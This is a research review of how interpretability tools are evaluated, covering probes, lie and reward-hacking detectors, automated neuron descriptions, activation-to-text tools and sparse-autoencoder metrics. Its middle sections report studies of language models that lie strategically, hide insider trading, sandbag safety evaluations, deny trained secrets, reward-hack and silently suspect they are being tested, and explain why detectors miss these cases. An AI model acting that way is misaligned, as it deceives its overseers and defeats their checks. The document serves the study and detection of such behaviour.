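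A probe could easily find the start of a phrase in BERT's last layer, yet deleting that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deleting them, though six is a small number. BERT could see the word it had to predict in these tests. When the researchers hid the word, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point.

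The last row is weaker evidence that BERT uses the grammatical labels than its 87-point drop suggests. BERT has 768 activations per word, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little, and deleting the same number at random did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the missing labels and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so the deletion had also removed other information.

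*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that this is a general fault of the deletion method. If most plural nouns in the data are also subjects, a classifier for plurals will partly rely on directions that encode subjects, and deleting those directions damages the encoding of both properties. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that more powerful interventions may remove the target property more completely but also damage other properties more. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore scores an intervention by the harmonic mean 2CS/(C + S), where C is how completely it changes the target property and S is how well it spares the others. An intervention that does nothing has a perfect S but a C of 0, so its score is 0. Researchers have also looked for less damaging ways to delete a property, including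 mean projection and LEACE (*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, 2025).

### Truth probes that learned something else

A probe for detecting lies needs labels that depend on what the model believes, and these are harder to assign than the verb labels linguists can provide. Researchers began with the simpler question of whether a probe can tell true statements from false ones.

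Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probe was 82.6 per cent accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of its training. Its accuracy fell to 40.8 per cent, worse than guessing, when they negated some of those facts to produce statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 52.6 per cent.

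Few statements in the original training data contained a negation, so the true ones usually named things that belong together, as in "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the false ones usually didn't. A probe that detected such associations would do well on these statements and badly on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in data like its training set, though they don't identify the feature. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

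Another method avoids truth labels during training. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No". A probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe for putting both near one half. Researchers hoped that few features of a network other than its knowledge would satisfy both terms.

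Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy these requirements. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest. Both terms would then be zero for every question, so the probe would be perfect by this standard even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

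The proof doesn't establish which feature training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues tested that too. They asked the language model Chinchilla about the sentiment of film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted perfectly which word ended the prompt. Two standard clustering methods also predicted the word with high accuracy.

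The researchers acknowledge that real data doesn't end in "Banana". In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave her opinion of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt only described Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her view on the questions that attitude affected. This is a serious problem for a truth probe, because a character's opinions are as consistent under negation as the model's own knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS first removes the most prominent difference, between the "Yes" and "No" endings, and then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

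### Where the examples of deception come from

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, trained linear probes to detect strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the training data as factual statements combined with standing instructions to be honest or deceptive. The positive and negative examples therefore differ in their instructions, so a probe could score well by detecting that the model had been told to deceive.

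The tests were less direct. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they covered a model hiding insider trading and one deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. One test compared deceptive responses with transcripts unrelated to deception. These differ in subject and setting as well as honesty, so the comparison with honest responses in the same scenario is more informative. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with 1 per cent false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found and corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, after which the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

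In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question the labels. Chughtai also co-wrote the Apollo paper. The three define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something, and argue that other behaviour can produce the same transcript.

A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be acting on reflex, much as a stick insect misleads predators without trying to. In the insider-trading test, the model is cast as a trading bot called Alpha, so it may be playing a role it thinks the user asked for. In a secret-agent scenario from another honesty benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its lie as fiction, describing its own posture and steady voice. A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very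 hard to convince it otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

Labels based on a model's written reasoning are clearer when the reasoning states an intention to deceive. But if all the positive examples contain such a statement, a probe may detect statements about deceiving and miss deception that the model doesn't mention. None of this shows that the existing probes fail. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on role-play might generalise to real deception, but they argue that researchers need confirmed examples of real deception to find out.

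Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) targets something simpler, statements that the model itself believes to be false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives the rule for instructed lies. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. The rule excludes errors made from ignorance, but the lies and honest replies still come from different instructions. In another of the benchmark's seven settings, described in *Telling FIBS* (2026), models are trained to answer wrongly only when the prompt opens with a trigger, such as a man's first name or an afternoon time. The lies then differ from the honest replies in the trigger, and the wrong answers may be reflexes of the kind Smith and colleagues describe.

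Smith and colleagues also examined an early version of a third setting, in which the user says that a correct answer would help with a weapon. Gemma 3 27B often produced a wrong answer followed immediately by a statement to the user that the error was deliberate, so these responses were poor examples of deception. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the setting.

A benchmark with several settings is useful even if each setting has a flaw, because a probe that has learned only to detect instructions should fail in settings without them. *Audits Need Access* uses this kind of test, training a probe on one kind of lie and testing it on others. Cooney and colleagues report that both main types of lie detector had balanced accuracy near chance in many Liars' Bench settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. A low score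 could mean that the detector is bad or that replies labelled as lies were not lies.

### Lies with some evidence of belief

Cooney and colleagues tried to settle this by training 13 models that hold a secret and deny it. One kind acts on a belief that the user is female but says it doesn't know the user's gender. It states the belief in its written reasoning, and they dropped training examples where this statement was missing. They also checked for the belief on new tasks, such as translating into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief in 78 per cent of such cases. Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on the 13 trained models and on a set of questions where ordinary models were told to lie.

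| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Apollo type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-type probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it still tended to give lies higher scores than honest replies. Its balanced accuracy was close to chance largely because Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies from another data set, which didn't suit these models. The probe also did poorly when instruction alone produced the gender secret, so training can't fully explain its poor performance. But the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which points to training as the cause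 of that probe's decline.

These tests also confound deception with topic, because models lie when asked about the user's gender and are honest when asked about, say, the user's age. A second model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the experiment favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had chosen training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. They describe this as circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some way to detect the lie.

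Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive with statements that mislead without being false. Even a perfect lie detector would miss this kind of deception, so a probe for falsehood covers only part of the construct.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means passing the test that determines a model's reward without doing the intended task, such as by finding the answer key. It seems easier to label than deception because it depends partly on what the model did. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire found the signal by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. The contrast in those examples therefore defines what the signal means, and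 any other difference between them could have become part of it.

As a check, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated the signal most. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an AI system that hid information in images to cheat. These passages are ordinary prose about the same idea, which is good evidence that the signal isn't just a quirk of code. They are weaker evidence that the signal is specific to cheating, because the strongest examples don't show how often it responds moderately to something harmless, such as an honest discussion of tests. The signal could also accompany reward hacking without helping to cause it.

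Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks. Its examples include copying a solution from memory, recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can do the last two and still solve the task honestly, so the count depends heavily on whether the labels treat them as hacking. Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases that a monitor of the model's written reasoning misses. When the two detectors disagree, either may be wrong, and only a label independent of both can show which.

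### From a benchmark score to an alarm

Reward hacking occurs in at least half of these attempts, so a detector that flagged every attempt would be right at least half the time. Deception that matters for safety is presumably much rarer, so a detector with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms among its flags.

Suppose that one transcript in 10,000 is bad, and a probe catches 95 per cent of bad transcripts and falsely flags 1 per cent of good ones. Its balanced accuracy is 97 per cent. Among a million transcripts, 100 are bad and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

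95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't depend on how common the bad cases are, so neither measures what share of the probe's alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the probe would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 good transcripts.

A probe can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at low false-alarm rates. The best probe in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsified results or claims. It caught 56.8 per cent of the bad runs when the threshold was set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it was set to flag 1 per cent. Because these false-alarm rates are per turn, a harmless run of 20 turns would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even at the stricter threshold, if errors on different turns were independent.

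*AgentDecept* tested versions of Gemini as agents, but its probe used the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts. The probe therefore can't have detected Gemini's intentions. Its high AUROC shows that the transcripts alone contain enough information to recognise much of the falsification, so a good score from a probe on the deceiving model's own activations wouldn't prove that it had found anything hidden.

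A probe can still be useful when most of its flags are false alarms. In the example above, reviewers who read only the flagged transcripts would read about 1 per cent of the total and find 95 per cent of the bad ones. Cooney and colleagues distinguish this modest use, as one auditing tool among several, from confident claims about what a model believes, which they think current detectors are far from being able to support.

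Either use depends on knowing the false-alarm rate, and small benchmarks can't establish a very low one. If a probe flags none of n good transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The instructed-deception data in *Telling FIBS* has 499 examples with an instruction to be honest, so a probe that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.6 per cent. To show a rate below one in 10,500, a developer would need more than 31,000 good transcripts with no false alarms, and those transcripts would have to resemble the ones the probe will be used on.

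## Automatic scores for written descriptions of neurons and features

Researchers who train a probe first choose a property, then look for it in the activations. Researchers can also start with a single internal unit and try to describe what it responds to. Large networks have too many units for people to do this by hand, so language models usually write and score the descriptions.

### Writing and scoring a description

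The unit may be a neuron, which contributes one number to a layer's activations, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder. A latent is one direction in the autoencoder's dictionary. Its activation is how much of that direction the autoencoder uses to rebuild the network's activations at a given point in a text.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 texts that activated it, with the activation for each token (a word or piece of a word), and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then predicted the activations from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Most descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

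*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two cheaper tasks because simulating every activation is expensive. In detection, a language model reads the description and picks out the texts that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the tokens marked in each text are the ones that activate the latent. The research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

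In its work on GPT-2, OpenAI took a score of at least 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest responses. It warned that such a description captures only a correlation, which may not hold on unfamiliar text, and leaves out the neuron's effects on the rest of the network. Researchers have since used average scores to judge whole sparse autoencoders. Treating a high average as evidence that the latents are features the network learned to compute goes well beyond OpenAI's interpretation of the score.

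### Descriptions that fit only the strongest examples

A simpler way to interpret a unit is to read the texts that activate it most and look for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the theme can depend on where the texts come from. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

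Bolukbasi and colleagues found that each BERT neuron they examined showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four collections of text. Two annotators, who didn't know which sets were random, both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and in 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. But they also both saw one in 82 per cent of the sets of sentences that lay furthest along random directions in BERT's activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that similar sentences have similar activations and each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

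Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each as a claim that the neuron responds to everything the description covers and to nothing else. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words and phrases that fit the description, and on average 64 per cent of these activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and the description covered only 50 per cent of them. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but did activate on part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

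Among the 300 descriptions, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to hide a correlation. The new test is also stricter than OpenAI's claim, since it counts even faint responses. Still, Huang and colleagues show why a false description can get a perfect score. The original score tested GPT-4's predictions on only ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five texts with the strongest activations all contain "2000", so they fit the description. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it and reveals the error is about 0.5 per cent.

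Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their descriptions suggest. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is" but set a neuron to the value it has when the year is 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, changing the neurons with the highest-scoring relevant descriptions worked about as well as changing random ones. Neurons selected by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words did much better, so a lack of suitable neurons doesn't fully explain the poor result. The result is stronger evidence against using the descriptions to edit a model than against the original score, which was never meant to measure effects on the output.

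### Random networks with describable latents

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the scores depend on the network having learned anything, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models. The language model Llama 3.1 70B then wrote descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder and did the fuzzing task.

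Some of the alterations involve the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Version of the network | What Heap and colleagues changed | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Well above chance |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Replaced all weights with noise of the same mean and variance | Overlaps with trained |
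| Randomised, excluding embeddings | As above, but kept the trained weights that turn tokens into embeddings and activations into output | Overlaps with trained |
| Step 0 | Used the original model before any training | Overlaps with trained |
| Control | Kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred | Near chance |

The detection task gave similar results, as did autoencoders of several sizes on a smaller model and a subset trained on ten times as much text.

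The control shows that the pipeline doesn't give everything a high score. It also suggests that the scores depend on each token having the same embedding wherever it occurs, which is true in a randomised network but not in the control. In a randomised network, the activations for "trainers" therefore have something in common that an autoencoder can pick out. One latent from the untrained model responded to "trainers" in all three of its listed examples, whether they concerned tennis coaches or running shoes. Another, from a randomised model, responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov.

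To check whether such latents were typical, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Let p(t) be the share of a latent's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

which is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if its activation is spread equally over eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the randomised networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way, which suggests that their latents mostly track one token or a few.

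The control's latents had the highest entropy, but they responded to many tokens with no common theme and their descriptions scored badly, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract. Latents with higher entropy also tended to have lower scores in the randomised networks. Only the trained network had a clear group of latents with both high entropy and high scores, whose descriptions stayed accurate across many different tokens. An average score hides this group because a latent that responds to one token can score just as well.

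### True descriptions of an untrained network

Heap and colleagues found that randomised versions of small models, such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia, had relatively low scores, and that the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. They tested only one family of models on ordinary text. They also cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

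They also cite *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) as finding that automatic scores separated trained one-layer language models from random ones. But the paper's appendix reports a higher median score for latents from a network with shuffled weights than for those from the trained network. Many of the shuffled network's latents responded to a single token, which made them easy to describe. The trained network scored higher only among the remaining latents. The result anticipates Heap and colleagues' finding and suggests the same cause.

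Human raters in that study favoured the trained network, but their ratings depended partly on whether a latent had a sensible effect on the predicted next token, which random weights can't produce. An automatic test of these effects also distinguished the two networks. The language model Claude used a latent's description to judge which tokens the latent made more likely. Its median accuracy was 74 per cent for the trained network and 50 per cent, the chance level, for the shuffled one.

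The random network's descriptions may nevertheless be correct. Suppose that the input x to a layer is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz + noise, where D is a matrix that mixes them. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

which is another mixture of the same few features. An autoencoder could recover them, and a description of one of them could be perfectly accurate even though the layer has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small artificial examples that random networks can create sparse structure of their own, and they leave open which effect explains their main results.

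Either way, the metric may measure how well a description fits a latent's activations, as it was designed to, but it does not measure whether the network learned to compute the feature. Probes on random networks raise the same problem.

### Corrupting the description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked whether scores fall when the description gets worse in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They represent a description as labels marking the inputs it applies to. In their example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test set has pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has perfect recall because it covers every picture that activates the neuron, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog picture activates it. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do either.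 It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

The missing labels test makes a correct description too narrow by removing half of its labels at random. The extra labels test makes the description too broad by adding as many false labels as there are true ones. The table shows the percentage of neurons for which each score fell noticeably, averaged over several vision and language models.

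| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, inputs sampled evenly | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |

Of the 18 scores, five passed both tests: ordinary correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, and two that combine precision and recall. Checking a description against only the strongest examples amounts to measuring recall, so it can't detect a description that is too broad. The second row uses the same kind of sampling as Bills and colleagues, and it fails for the same reason as in Huang and colleagues' example of the years. If a concept applies to one input in 10,000, doubling its labels adds a false label to about one more input in 10,000. A sample with 25 random inputs has only about a 0.25 per cent chance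 of including one of these falsely labelled inputs.

Sampling evenly also causes problems when a latent is rarely active. Bricken and colleagues tried weighting their examples by how often each kind occurs in ordinary text. Nearly all the weight then fell on examples where the latent was inactive, so a simulator could score well by almost always predicting zero.

As a positive control, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose concepts they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation on evenly sampled inputs did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on a half-and-half mix of the strongest inputs and random ones reached 0.66. They consider passing their tests necessary but not sufficient. The tests wouldn't solve the problem of random networks, for example, because "the word trainers"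 is neither too broad nor too narrow for a latent that responds only to that word.

### Tools that translate activations into text

Newer tools describe the network's state at one point in a text instead of a single unit. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) warn that such tools are hard to evaluate because of text inversion, in which an oracle may recover the input text from the activations and work out its answer from that, without detecting anything the model has computed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to provide nothing beyond what the describing model could get from the input. A high score on those tasks is therefore not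 evidence that a tool has access to the model's internals.

A model that has learned a secret word makes a better positive control. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models that had learned a word in training but did not reveal it in their outputs. They knew the right answer, so they could also check how far to trust the oracle's answers, which come with no measure of confidence. When the oracle answered in its own words, the best-calibrated measure of confidence was how often twenty sampled answers agreed.

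Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One describes an activation vector h (the list of activations at one point) in words, and the other tries to rebuild h from the description alone. If ĥ is the rebuilt version and h̄ the average vector, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

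FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. As they point out, this objective does not require the description to be readable or even related in meaning to h, and the descriptions often contained false details. They also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude Opus 4.6's plan for a rhyme, then steered the model with the resulting difference in the rebuilt activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

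Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tools to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions mentioned such suspicion more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. But text inversion could produce the same pattern, because the describing model might itself recognise that a test is artificial.

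In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a judge model checked each claim in a description against the source text. For four tools that Anthropic had released, between 76 and 93 per cent of claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. A second model that saw only the description could still pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Some of these resemble the real name, which may be enough to help rebuild the activations.

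A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. For example, descriptions of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model had inferred that a user writing in English was a native Russian speaker, and this led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find faulty training data. Claims about the text that the text contradicts are harder to defend.

Lek and colleagues also trained tools for three open models and found that false or unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlations between FVE and a combined index of these faults were 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Both quantities changed over the same training runs, so the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes the faults. A different training objective limited the increase in faults while keeping much of the gain in usefulness, which suggests that making the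 tools more useful need not increase the faults.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, scored natural language autoencoders on the tasks they are meant to help with, including recognising when a hint has misled a model and when a model has silently fabricated something. Performance improved on every task early in training, but longer training could reduce it on some. Training an autoencoder for longer to improve its reconstruction score may therefore make it less useful for auditing.

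## Quality scores for sparse autoencoders

A description score rates a single latent, but researchers who design sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need to compare whole dictionaries and know which is closer to the features the language model uses. Nobody has a list of those features, so all the scores in use are proxies.

### The autoencoder and its scores

An SAE takes a list x of a network's activations and computes

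z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z holds the activations of the latents and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The function f sets most latents to zero, and each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁]

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises heavy use of the latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k strongest for each input, and BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to rebuild x using only the first part of its dictionary.

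The method assumes that x is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. If so, an SAE that reconstructs x accurately from a few latents should have found those directions. But the loss measures only reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, so a dictionary of other directions that reconstructs x as accurately from as few latents scores just as well.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected the main scores into what became the standard test suite. Besides automatic description scores, researchers rely on five others.

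| Score | Calculation | Proxy for |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Share of the variation in x that x̂ reproduces | Having found the model's own directions |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a probe that reads only the k latents most informative about a concept | Each concept having its own latent or small group |
| RAVEL | Average of how well an edit changes one fact and how well it spares others | Separate latents for separate facts |
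| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Share of a probe's bias that disappears when N latents are set to zero | An unwanted concept being confined to a few latents |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Harm to one probe minus average harm to related probes when N latents are set to zero | Related concepts having separate latents |

For RAVEL, researchers copy some latent values from "Tokyo" into the model's processing of "Paris". A good edit changes the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its output for the language Parisians speak as French.

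SCR starts with a probe for profession trained on biased data in which, say, every doctor is a man. Researchers zero the N latents most associated with gender and test the probe on balanced data. If the biased probe is 60 per cent accurate, an unbiased one is 90 per cent, and zeroing the latents raises the biased probe to 75 per cent, SCR is 0.5. For TPP, they train one probe for each of four professions and zero the N latents that matter most to one probe. If that probe's accuracy falls by 30 points and the others' by an average of 5, TPP is 0.25. N is usually 10 for both scores.

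### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested explained variance on artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by summing about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so a perfect solution was possible.

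When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real models, all four kinds explained about 71 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. The same explained variance can therefore go with a roughly fivefold difference in recovery. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

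These features occurred independently, unlike real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a larger artificial model with correlated features, some of which can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". On this model, Matryoshka SAEs learned the best latents despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed well without learning the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tried their own four SAEs on the same data and also found that explained variance was a poor guide to feature recovery, but in their tests Matryoshka recovered features worst. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, so testing on known features doesn't by itself show which design is best.

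On real language models, researchers can at least check whether better reconstruction comes with more dependable latents. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raised the number of latents that a TopK SAE may use at once from 32 to 128. Reconstruction improved, but the average chance that a rarely active latent stayed active after the text was paraphrased fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Some of those latents may respond to wording, and those should switch off when the wording changes.

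*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, SAEs came close to the reference on reconstruction and sparse probing. But by a strict standard, only 2 per cent of one SAE's latents matched latents in the reference, compared with 29 per cent at 50 million tokens. So two SAEs can get similar scores with largely different latents. The reference isn't ground truth, though, and both SAEs may be useful descriptions of the same activations.

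### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model and trained SAEs on it. Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. Their three baselines were:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
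- a frozen encoder, which fixes at random the pattern each latent responds to and lets training adjust only the threshold and the decoder.

In the headline comparison, the baselines "match" trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but the baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with about 160 latents active at a time.

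| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. The interpretability figure apparently also comes from the soft-frozen decoder, since the paper elsewhere reports 0.88 for that baseline. No single baseline equals the trained SAE on every score. Across two models, three layers and two designs, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with three training runs each.

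One could object that the soft-frozen baseline isn't random enough to serve as a null control. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of any random starting direction. But a latent doesn't have to get that close to be useful. A direction d that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start r can have the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

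where training is free to choose u, as long as it is perpendicular to r. The latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

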